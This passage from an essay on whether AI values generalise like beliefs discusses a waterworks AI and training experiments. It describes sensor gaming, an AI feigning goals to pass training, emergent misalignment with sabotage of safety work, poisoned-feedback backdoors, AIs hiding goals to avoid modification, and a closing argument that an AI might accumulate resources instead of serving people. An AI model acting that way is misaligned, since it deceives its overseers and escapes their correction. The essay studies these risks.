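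Developers could make the goals lead to different actions by letting the AI move the sensor on 1% of training nights. The AI that wants a high reading will then dip the sensor in the jug of bottled water, which gives a reading of 1.0 but leaves the purity at 0.2.

| Training | Average score, wants clean water | Average score, wants a high reading |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor never moves | 0.900 | 0.900 |
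| The sensor can move on 1% of nights, and overseers test the water by hand | 0.900 | 0.893 |
| The sensor can move on 1% of nights, and overseers read the display | 0.900 | 0.901 |

Training can therefore penalise a wrong goal, but only if someone sets up a case that exposes it and judges that case correctly. Overseers who trust the display would train the AI towards the wrong goal.

Reality also corrects some beliefs only weakly, despite the slogan about reality hitting back. Suppose a pollutant gets into the river on 1 night in 10,000, and the AI thinks it happens on 1 night in 100,000. This error raises its average prediction loss by about 0.00014 nats per night, some 1,600 times less than the error about cloudy mornings does. If the AI trained on a few thousand nights and none of them had a pollutant, its overconfidence would even have slightly improved its score. Prediction error corrects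 mistakes about common events much faster than mistakes about rare ones, including those that would poison the town.

### Whether developers can supply the missing penalty

Developers deliberately train an AI's values, and in one online discussion a critic of the asymmetry claim argued that this training closes the gap. The claim's defender had first argued that defects in reasoning show up everywhere. A system that reasons badly about astrophysics will probably reason badly about economics too, but a system that cares little about human welfare may predict both well. Developers can give an AI an accurate model of the economy by teaching it to reason, supplying some basic facts and letting it work out the rest. The defender saw no such shortcut for making it *want* the economy to be in some complicated state.

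The critic replied that all this depends on what developers choose to train. Suppose half the examples in training and in every later test reward the model for doing the right thing. The algorithm will then adjust the model for a wrong preference just as it does for a factual error.

This is correct as a description of the algorithm. The defender answered that such training still leaves wrong goals unpunished in ways that have no parallel for beliefs. In his example, developers want an AI that plays Atari games well and also wants to fill the universe with diamond. The AI they train might instead want to calculate digits of pi, and realise that acting as though it wanted diamonds is the best way to do that. It would score as well as the AI the developers had in mind. The defender also pointed out that practice at one Atari game tends to improve an AI's play at others but doesn't make it care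 more about diamonds. An AI with half of the skills it needs would have a reason to acquire the rest, but if training gave it half of the goal, such as a fondness for carbon atoms, nothing would pull it towards the other half.

The critic disputed the point about half-learned goals, arguing that as a model learns, its mistakes become subtler and the feedback becomes more fine-grained. A model that has learned never to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will get a bad score when that case comes up and will learn the exception. Similarly, a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk. The critic thought it was a mistake to discuss influences on an AI's values in the abstract, because the only influence is training, which developers control.

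This answer holds as long as the overseers keep finding the finer cases and judging them correctly. It doesn't address the AI that wants digits of pi, which could learn the exception about Nazis as easily as a well-meaning AI could, since it only has to know what its overseers approve of. But the pi example shows only that training would not remove such an AI, not that training would produce one. As with Turner's trash-collecting AI, a concern for diamonds could have led to the rewarded behaviour more directly than a plot to calculate pi.

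Another participant thought reality does punish bad goals. Someone who feels no pain will burn their hand badly on a stove, and an agent whose goals threaten others risks being destroyed or modified by them. These pressures are real, but they favour goals that keep the agent intact or that its neighbours tolerate. An AI with bad goals could avoid being destroyed or modified by hiding what it wants, or by becoming too strong for anyone to stop.

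### Skills that repair themselves

The asymmetry may matter most after training ends. One researcher who accepts it gives the example of a model that has learned a false rule of thumb that problems involving logarithms nearly always have answers starting with the digit 2. The model later uses this rule while designing a suspension bridge. When the simulated bridge behaves wrongly in a storm, the model traces the fault to the logarithm and stops relying on the rule. No developer has to step in, because the false rule interferes with the model's own goal of designing a bridge that stands.

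The same researcher then imagines training that was meant to teach a model to be nice but sometimes rewarded flattery. The model comes to value seeming nice and making people depend on it. Suppose it notices this about itself. It might decide to change, but it would base that decision on its current values, which include making people depend on it. No event like a bridge collapse would show it that this value was a mistake. People similarly judge their evolved traits by what they want now. A student whose heart races in an exam tries to calm down because a response that evolved for escaping predators is getting in the way of something the student wants. Few people who use contraception feel that they ought to bring their desires back into line with reproduction.

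The example leaves out an AI that wants its developers to correct its values. Such an AI would treat a report about its flattery much as the bridge designer treats the storm. The researcher grants this, but replies that developers must first give the AI that desire and make it strong enough to override its other desires. The AI's taste for flattery could also affect whose corrections it listens to.

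Faulty training does less harm to skills than to values. Developers never know exactly what their training rewards, because labels contain mistakes and software contains bugs. If someone meant to train a model on weather records and loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model would still learn something from it. A mistake in training for values could teach a different value, and there is no reason to expect that value to be useful. The model with the best score also might not have the best values. For example, a model that cared about people might stop after millions of calculus problems to consider whether solving more was a good use of its time, and so score lower than a model that kept working.

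### Learning without a supervisor

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches AI designs modelled on the brain, tries to identify what the two sides disagree about. He divides learning into generating new ideas, selecting those that work and building further ideas on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite getting no new data from outside, because they have a sense of which ideas make sense and fit together. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, could do something similar because it had a simulator that always detected checkmate correctly.

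According to Byrnes, the loop works in any orderly universe because experiments and consistency checks provide unlimited accurate feedback on whether an idea is correct and whether a plan works. He sees no equivalent source of feedback on whether something is good. (Some philosophers think moral truths could provide it, which is a question about how good values relate to true beliefs.) As a learner goes round the loop, it also creates situations that its designer never considered, and its values may not keep up with them as its skills do.

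Byrnes doubts that evolution is a close parallel to AI training, so he uses a fable instead. A demigod called Ev designs the first humans 100,000 years ago to reproduce successfully. She gives them brains that learn, along with sensible drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury, and tests them in the Africa of that time. When she returns today, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Their brains have not changed, and nobody gave them new training data. They invented all of these things by repeating the loop.

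Not everyone thinks Ev would be disappointed. Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both pointed to how well humans have done by evolution's standard, since there are billions of them and most still want children. Byrnes replies that Ev's verdict depends on what she wanted, which the fable leaves open. The fable does establish that she would be surprised. Her designs produced the behaviour she wanted in the conditions where she tested them, but they didn't give people the goal she had in mind. That difference became important once people could remake their surroundings.

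Byrnes accepts that the analogy is limited, since Ev left for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch, test and retrain an AI. He wrote that the AI models then available to the public didn't run the whole loop by themselves to any significant degree, because they lost most of what they worked out during a task when it ended, and people had to choose what was worth keeping. On this view, the asymmetry does little harm while people select the ideas, but becomes dangerous as they hand that job over to AI.

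### The case that good values carry further

Beren Millidge defends the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His evidence is that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the systems they score. Developers often build one by adding a small component, sometimes a single layer, to a large language model that already represents the text's meaning. Millidge argues that if judging outcomes requires adding so little to a model, the ability to judge them should be more robust than the ability to bring them about.

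Quintin Pope reached a similar conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Byrnes summarises the argument the two share by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is quite sure he is against making one. People can have clear preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. An AI that learned those preferences could apply them to abilities it acquired later, and could ask someone when it was unsure.

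Millidge is probably right that a capable model contains most of what it needs to recognise what people want, so a small component added to it can be enough. But this also means the component is reliable only on the kinds of cases its training examples covered. The model that learned to get high scores with words like "wedding" and "family" was exploiting a reward model that scored such text too highly. Opposing plagues is an easy case because everyone recognises a plague, but the jug of bottled water is harder because the display looks better than it would if the water were clean.

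Byrnes traces the disagreement to an assumption about motives. If an AI is firmly motivated to do what people want, that motive can guide it in a very wide range of situations, as Millidge and Pope say. The pessimists doubt that training produces a motive that would survive the AI rethinking its options and itself. Both could be right about different systems, since an assistant that checks with its users every few minutes depends less on its values than one that runs a research programme alone for a year.

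### What training experiments have found

If good values generalise well, training a model to behave well in one subject should improve its behaviour in others. The claim that learning half of a goal does not lead a model towards the rest suggests otherwise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by adding a small amount of training on good behaviour to otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026).

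The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations that called for them in 12 fields, including law, engineering and health. In one, a user can't find a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. A good assistant would withdraw the claim and stick to evidence the user can check. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's training data with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. They also trained three variants.

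| What the 5% contained | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in all fields | 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit | Better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points |
| All fields except health and science | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those from training on all fields |
| Health only | 19 tests, among them cheating at code and deception | Better on 17, with an average gain of 11.3 points |
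| Conversations in all fields, rewarded only for general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant improvement |

The most striking result came from the run on health alone. The added training concerned medical conversations, yet the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues considered whether the model had just become more cautious. The model trained on all fields refused more often than the model it was compared with, in 2.7% of everyday chats rather than 1.5%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only cases in which neither model refused. It might also have learned to recognise tests. On the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, where recognition should be harder, it improved on 14, by an average of 3.6 points. That is well below the overall average of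 9.1, so recognising tests could account for some of the gain, though the two sets of tests also measure different things.

Bad behaviour spreads in much the same way, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues recount that Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code could also begin to give harmful advice and behave deceptively in unrelated conversations. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models information about ways to cheat on tasks, then trained them on tasks that allowed it. The models began trying to sabotage safety work at about the point when they learned to cheat. Jagadeesh and colleagues produced the effect themselves by training a model to give bad medical advice, and its score on a general misalignment test then fell by 0.36.

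A popular explanation is that a language model learns from text to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them. Rewarding the model for one dishonest habit makes it more like a dishonest character, who has other bad habits too. Wichers and colleagues (2025) reported a result that fits this account. Models instructed to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave later without such instructions. The rewarded behaviour was the same, but a character who misbehaves on request is different from one who does it unprompted. *may research note*, a report of early results from 2026, examined the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to different values. The closeness of two directions partly predicted how alignment training would spread, with a correlation of 0.32 against a realistic maximum of about 0.63.

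In current language models, some good values do bring others with them, and the critic in the online discussion was right to reject the idea that half of a goal exerts no pull. But the direction of the pull depends on what the overseers reward. An AI's prediction about the river moves towards 0.9 no matter who trains the AI. An AI that gives medical advice becomes more honest in general if its overseers reward good advice, and worse in general if they reward bad advice. In the run that rewarded general helpfulness, the overseer scored identical conversations differently, and they had no significant effect. The links between values therefore spread an overseer's influence, including the effects of its mistakes.

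Training meant to shape a model's values does not always change how it behaves in realistic settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment with about 230,000 invented documents, including news stories and film plots, in which an AI faces a choice and acts well. One model trained on these documents, a second on documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. In realistic chats and agentic tasks, the good and bad documents made no consistent difference. On one test, the model trained on bad behavior behaved better than the one trained on good behavior.

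On every chat test in that experiment except one about blackmail, the models' behaviour improved during the training in mathematics and code, although nothing in that training rewarded good behaviour. This challenges the view that skills and values never improve together. Perhaps a model that reasons better also cares more, but the models could equally have become better at working out what a good answer looks like, or at noticing a test. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

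None of these results would surprise Soares, who wrote in 2022 that AIs would do better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would not reassure him. That makes his position hard to test. He admits it is inconvenient that most of the warning he expects has already arrived, so people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late. He does say that a better scientific understanding of intelligence, or seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without the turn, could change his mind. Byrnes similarly holds that evidence from models that don't yet learn by themselves can't settle the question.

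A more direct test would train a model to behave well, then train it for a long time only on whether its work succeeds, and check what it values at the end. The available studies only approach this. In the main experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the training in good behaviour continued throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effects would last without reinforcement. When the researchers later trained that model on bad medical advice, its score for general misalignment fell by only 0.08, which suggests that the good behaviour had taken hold. But the comparison model, whose score fell by 0.36, had not been through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain the difference. In OpenAI's experiment with documents, the reasoning training removed most of the influence of both the good and the bad stories. We would expect this if nothing outside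 training holds values in place, though the stories may also have been too weak an influence to begin with.

### When the observations are forged

The river corrects the AI's beliefs only through what the AI observes. Suppose a forger controls every observation of the river, during training and afterwards, and makes it look cloudy on 60% of mornings after rain when the true figure is 90%. An AI that correctly believed 90% would now make worse predictions than one that believed 60%, and its penalty would be

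0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

nats per observation. Training would push it from the truth to the forgery, and would push harder than it pushed the other AI from 0.6 towards the truth. The process is the same in both cases, since prediction error only ever measures the distance between a model's expectations and its inputs. This is how researchers got language models to believe that cakes bake at 450°F.

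Few forgeries are complete. If the forger overlooks a technician's hand samples, which make up 5% of the AI's observations, an AI that expects the samples and the sensor to agree will predict worse than one that learns to predict them separately, by about 0.011 nats per observation. This loss is small but constant, and it adds up over a few thousand observations, so the AI learns that the two sources differ. To work out which one tracks the river, the AI has to find other things that depend on the river, such as how quickly the filters clog.

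Values also depend on observations, but usually on fewer of them. The filters, the hospital and the technician can all expose a false belief about the water, while the overseers' scores may come from a single display. A forger who controls that display during training can therefore affect what the AI wants, even if the AI has plenty of genuine evidence about the water.

Damage to an AI's values can also outlast damage to its beliefs. Suppose someone feeds false readings to both the AI and its overseers for a year, and the AI learns to believe the readings and to want them high. When the forgery stops, the AI's predictions begin to fail, and if the AI is still learning, its beliefs about the river recover within weeks. It now knows that a high reading doesn't guarantee clean water, but it still wants the high reading, and someone would have to notice that and retrain it.

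## Whether good values depend on true beliefs

The claim that good values depend on true beliefs combines two ideas. An AI needs true beliefs to act well on the values it already has, and it needs accurate feedback during training to learn good values. Someone can accept both and still think that true beliefs don't guarantee good values, since an AI could know everything about a water supply without caring about the people who drink from it.

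### False beliefs and careless ones

On the night of the replay attack, the waterworks AI had good values but poisoned the town because it acted on a false belief. In an online discussion, one participant treated this kind of failure as a separate problem from giving an AI the right values, and thought developers should solve it by designing how the AI forms beliefs. No design can rule out false beliefs, but the participant expected statistical results showing that harmful ones are unlikely and become rarer as the AI observes and thinks more. This expectation is reasonable for ordinary errors, but not when someone forges the observations.

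The participant also considered an AI that discovers a truth its designers don't know, so the action that serves them best looks evil to them. Perhaps the AI should want to shut down in such extreme circumstances, in case the discovery is a mistake. Another participant worried that an AI following this rule would shut down whenever it did original research.

People don't always excuse a sincere false belief. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of emigrants and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought the man was guilty of their deaths, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

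Being morally responsible for an act requires a certain awareness, which philosophers call the epistemic condition on moral responsibility. A common view is that ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that blame for ignorance is hard to establish. If an engineer didn't check a sensor because she didn't realise she should, we have to ask whether she was to blame for not realising it. If an earlier lapse explains that, we have to ask the same about the lapse, and keep going back until we find something she knew was wrong when she did it. Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. Critics answer that failing to notice a risk can show how little someone cares about the people at risk.

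The law has a more practical test. In a 1947 case about a sunken barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. By that standard, an AI is negligent if it skips the technician's check in the town where 1% of clean-looking readings are fakes. The check has a burden of 0.2 units and, if it catches nine fakes in ten, prevents 0.9 units of expected harm (0.01 × 0.9 × 100).

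But the AI may have skipped the check because of bad values or because of a false belief. If it counts a poisoning as a loss of only 0.5 units, the check seems to prevent just 0.0045 units of harm. If it cares about the town properly but thinks that only one reading in 100,000 is fake, the check seems to prevent just 0.0009 units. An AI that cares about the town has a reason to find out about the water, so one that forms its beliefs carelessly may well lack good values. Good beliefs then depend partly on good values, which is the reverse of the dependence claim.

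### Learning values from false feedback

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested how false feedback can corrupt what a model learns. They imagined a dishonest rater who adds a secret word to requests for harmful help and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. When they corrupted 0.5% of the training data, the reward model's accuracy at identifying the harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% on requests containing the word. The language model trained against the reward model was harder to corrupt. They had to poison about 5% of the data before it reliably gave harmful answers, an amount that one of 20 raters could supply if each rated the same number of answers.

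An AI can also corrupt the evidence about what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

Accurate feedback is important for learning good values, and its accuracy depends first on what the overseers believe. Even a gullible AI could learn good values from well-informed overseers. The ability to recognise false feedback protects an AI's values only if the AI already wants to learn what people actually want. Otherwise, it has no reason to discount a false score that training rewards it for matching.

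### Two directions of fit

The classic argument that values are separate from beliefs comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." People can use reason to learn what is true and which actions lead to which results, but Hume thought reason could not move them to act unless they already wanted something. He added that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A passion, such as fear of something that doesn't exist, can rest on a false belief, but Hume held that the belief is then unreasonable, not the passion.

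In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, he should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should change the list. Philosophers now say that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world while desires are supposed to make the world fit them.

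When an accurate reading shows a pollutant, the waterworks AI should stop believing that the tank is clean but keep wanting it to be clean. If the reading also removed the desire, the AI would have no reason to treat the water. This explains why a failed prediction can correct a belief without correcting a value.

A mind can combine facts and values in a single representation. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Ruth Millikan discussed signals that both describe and direct, such as the call a hen uses to tell her chicks that there is food and that they should come. A network trained only to operate a valve might have a similar internal state that means both "the water is clean" and "open the valve". The second participant in the discussion of false beliefs expected facts and values to be hard to separate in language models, as they are in people. They proposed training a value into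 a model and then looking for a set of true or false facts that would make the model abandon that value.

Nick Bostrom applied a Humean view to AI in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build, so it doesn't imply that intelligent machines will probably be malevolent. It allows for some limits, since a system with no concept of water can't have the goal of clean water. An AI must therefore know something about the world to have good values, but the waterworks AI still had a concept of clean water while it was being fooled.

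### Whether better knowers find better values

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, an AI that is very good at discovering truths might discover that poisoning a town is wrong, but it would still have to care. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. David Brink (1986) and others reply that an "amoralist" could know that an act is wrong and be unmoved.

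Defenders of the link answer that the amoralist only knows what other people call wrong. Even if they are right, this wouldn't reassure the town. An AI could predict every verdict of the best moral philosophers and everything that will happen in the tank, and lack only the kind of moral knowledge that brings motivation with it. No test of its predictions would reveal that it doesn't care.

Learning to predict the world also may not lead an AI to moral truths. Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that physicists need protons to explain a trail in a cloud chamber, but that a person's upbringing is enough to explain why they think it wrong when they see children burning a cat, whether or not it is wrong. Nicholas Sturgeon (1985) answered that moral facts do explain events, since Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did. If Sturgeon is right, moral concepts would help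 an AI make predictions, but it could use them to predict what cruel people will do without objecting to it.

Realists have a stronger argument if some goals are irrational in themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Perhaps a perfectly rational mind couldn't have this preference, but the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence in his thesis.

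In another online discussion, a participant suggested that if people really want certain values, strong arguments for those values probably exist, and advanced minds would discover them. Someone replied that human values look like an accident of how one species evolved, like a taste for vanilla ice cream, which nobody expects every advanced alien to share. The first participant thought aliens with bodies and a planet like ours might well like ice cream. That seems fair, but an AI doesn't have a body like ours and didn't evolve on a similar planet.

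### Desires as beliefs about what is good

Another way to challenge Hume is to say that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. The philosopher David Lewis tested this idea mathematically in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996). In a simple version, everything has a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. The strength of an agent's desire for something should then equal the probability the agent assigns to that thing being good.

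Suppose the waterworks AI considers whether the plant will release water tonight and whether releasing it would be good, and thinks all four combinations are equally likely.

| | Releasing would be good | Releasing would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The plant releases water | 25% | 25% |
| The plant holds it back | 25% | 25% |

The AI believes there is a 50% chance that releasing water is good. Lewis measures its desire for a release by how good things are on average in the cases where the plant releases water. That is also 0.5, so the desire and the belief agree so far.

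Now the AI learns only that the bottom-right combination is false. The other three now have a chance of one third each, so the chance that releasing would be good rises to two thirds. But the two combinations in the top row are still equally likely, so the desire stays at 0.5. Lewis proved that, apart from trivial cases, the equality can't hold after every possible piece of new information.

Lewis's proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way, that learning doesn't change how good each complete possibility is, and that the desire for an action depends on how good things are likely to be *given* the news that the action happens. The last assumption belongs to evidential decision theory. Byrne and Hájek (1997) argued that the result needn't hold in causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about. Huw Price (1989) proposed that a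 desire matches the belief that an action would be good on the assumption that it happens, a belief that stays at 0.5 in the example. John Broome (1991) identified desire with the expected amount of good, and Hájek and Pettit (2004) suggested that what counts as "good" could shift with the agent's beliefs. Lewis refuted the simplest version of the idea, but desires could still be tied to beliefs in other ways.

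Whether or not people's goals depend on their beliefs, developers could build an AI whose goals depend on its beliefs about what is good or what the town wants. Suppose it adds fluoride to the water because it is 90% sure the town wants this. A forged petition lowers its confidence to 20%, so it stops. A Humean would say that only a belief changed, and that the AI's basic desire to do what the town wants stayed the same. That seems right, but this design lets a forger redirect the AI with false reports about the town's wishes as well as false readings from the tank.

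### Goals that behaviour can't reveal

The town might try to learn what its AI values by watching what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann studied the reverse case, in which an AI watches people to learn what they want, but their result applies to both. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. False beliefs belong to the planner, along with biases and poor memory. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching longer would reveal nothing new.

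Suppose the engineers know that the AI opens the valve whenever the reading is low and keeps it shut whenever the reading is high. Several explanations fit this behavior perfectly.

| What the AI wants | What it thinks a low reading means | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | The water is clean | It picks the best action for its goal |
| Harm | The water is foul | It picks the best action for its goal |
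| Harm | The water is clean | It picks the worst action for its goal |
| To open the valve on low readings and shut it on high ones | Nothing in particular | It picks the best action for its goal |
| Nothing | Nothing in particular | It responds by reflex |

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

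Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this helps in choosing between accounts of what an AI wants and how well it chooses, and find that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. A programmer can turn an account in which the AI wants healthy people and chooses well into one in which it wants harm and chooses badly by reversing two signs, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The account in which the AI wants nothing is also about as short as possible, because it adds very little to a description of the behaviour.

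A sensible account of a person is probably longer than the account in which the person wants nothing, because it would have to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If it took 50 more bits, a standard preference for simplicity would make it about a quadrillion times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it, and the lengths depend partly on the programming language.

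People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what behaviour is reasonable, and that an AI would need such assumptions too. They connect this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

With modest assumptions, the town could get evidence that separates "believes it clean, wants health" from "believes it foul, wants harm":

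- The engineers could give the AI a technician's sample showing that the tank is foul. If it accepts the sample, an AI that wants health will keep the valve shut and one that wants harm will open it.
- They could let the AI receive hospital reports. An AI that learns normally will discover that people stay well after low readings. If it wants harm, it should then start opening the valve on high readings instead.
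- They could look inside the AI for the state that represents clean water. Suppose they already think the healthy account is 90% likely, and a probe that is right 95% of the time indicates that the AI thought the water was clean. The healthy account is then about 99.4% likely.

Each of these tests assumes something about how the AI forms beliefs, so someone could always insist that the AI misread the technician's sample too. Looking inside the AI has a similar problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might have a better one. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to charm him by losing and trusts his confidence. Her program would show that she wants the money if it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were high.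 But this works only if the variable labelled "cards" actually represents the cards, which is the problem of semantic grounding again.

The result doesn't imply that there is no fact about what the AI wants. davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, goes further and calls the division into beliefs and desires "fundamentally non-unique." He jokes about an AI that removes all the oxygen from the atmosphere by mistake and then regrets that no humans are left to ask for feedback. Instead of looking for good intentions, he would score an AI on what it would do in every situation, including rare ones.

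Scoring an AI in this way requires an accurate model of the world. In the comments, davidad suggests that if the model's probabilities were within 1% of the true ones, its errors could add only about one percentage point to the chance of failure. At the waterworks, if the model gave a policy a 0.1% chance of poisoning the town, the real chance might be 1.1%, which is already too high when a poisoning is worth −100. Turner also objects that some policies would almost certainly exploit flaws in the scoring to do harm while getting a good score. Judging AIs by outcomes removes the need to divide them into beliefs and values, but it makes safety depend on the accuracy of the judge's beliefs.

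### Building a knower without goals

If beliefs and values are separate, developers might be able to build a system that has only beliefs. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on davidad's post, thought researchers were paying too little attention to "purely epistemic" AI. He suggested that an accurate enough model of the world could imitate human researchers, and that these imitations could work on alignment faster than people can. Roman Leventov replied that nothing is purely epistemic, because everything acts to some degree to confirm its own model. But he agreed that training on human feedback makes language models more goal-directed, which suggests that developers can at least limit how goal-directed a model becomes.

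The best-developed proposal is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to develop an alternative to the large companies' models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had already proposed keeping such a system free of goals by making its training objective independent of its effects on the world. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state the premise that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about what happens. In their view, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give errors about one category double weight.

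The system learns from data that records who said what. If a supplier writes that a batch of chemicals is clean, the record shows only that the supplier wrote this, and the system must judge separately whether the batch is clean. Suppose 95% of batches are clean, and the supplier calls every clean batch clean but also calls 80% of dirty batches clean. The supplier's statement should then raise the system's estimate that this batch is clean only to about 96%. If people wrote a million web pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the system would learn about those people but would not conclude that they are right.

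Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make an exception for direct measurements, which enter the data as facts. A replayed sensor reading could therefore enter as a fact. A careful designer could record only that the cable delivered a reading of 0.2, not that the tank was clean. But Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately manipulated data from their analysis, so the design doesn't yet address the attack on the waterworks.

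Training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. A forecast can still affect what it forecasts. If the Predictor announces a 90% chance of a bottled water shortage, people might stockpile and make the forecast accurate, but a forecast of 10% might keep them calm and also be accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose asking the Predictor how likely a shortage would be *if* it announced each figure. They admit that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. Someone also has to choose which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits to the least, whereas Bengio and colleagues also allow the surrounding software to choose the safer forecast.

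That software also contains a guardrail. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system acts and if it does nothing, then takes the difference in log odds. If opening the valve carries a 1% chance of illness and keeping it shut a 0.1% chance, the difference is about 2.3, so a guardrail with a limit of 2 would block the action. If a replay led the Predictor to rate both options as equally safe, the difference would be zero and the guardrail would allow the valve to open.

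The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor with hidden goals. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most *R* × *C*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training score, before training favours any of them, and *C* is the factor by which training could increase that share. Suppose a harmful plan would work only if the Predictor underestimated danger on 40 separate questions, with an independent one-in-two chance each time. About one Predictor in a trillion would underestimate the danger on all 40. If training could multiply this share by 1,000, the chance would still be about one in a billion.

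The argument is much weaker if a single internal flaw could cause all 40 errors, because the errors would not be independent. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* and *C* should be small, but they haven't measured either in a working system. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from one honest mistake, as happened at the waterworks. Bengio and colleagues don't provide a finished method for converting the data, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as still under way.

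Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2026) claims that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Honesty here means giving calibrated estimates without trying to influence anyone, so an honest system can still be wrong. The paper also concedes that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

The design only partly supports separateness because it still depends on values, which people must supply by deciding which harms the guardrail should check for and how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor is not guaranteed to reach moral truth, and that contested moral claims enter its data as records of who made them. It could therefore predict whether the town would call an outcome harmful without determining whether the town was right.

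Separation also makes deception harder to detect in one respect. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system averages over them and doesn't seek an experiment to distinguish them. It wouldn't send a technician to the tank or change the chlorine dose to see whether the sensor responds. Someone else has to decide to investigate, and the Predictor can then estimate what each test would reveal. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

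### An AI that doubts it should be aligned

According to an argument posted online in December 2025, better philosophical reasoning could make an AI less aligned. Philosophers disagree about what values are, so a competent AI should be uncertain too. It should give some probability to moral realism, and therefore to the possibility that it ought to follow an objective morality when this conflicts with what people want. It might also conclude that its real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, which could differ from anyone else's. A sensible agent might then gather resources and keep its options open until it knew more, instead of simply serving people.

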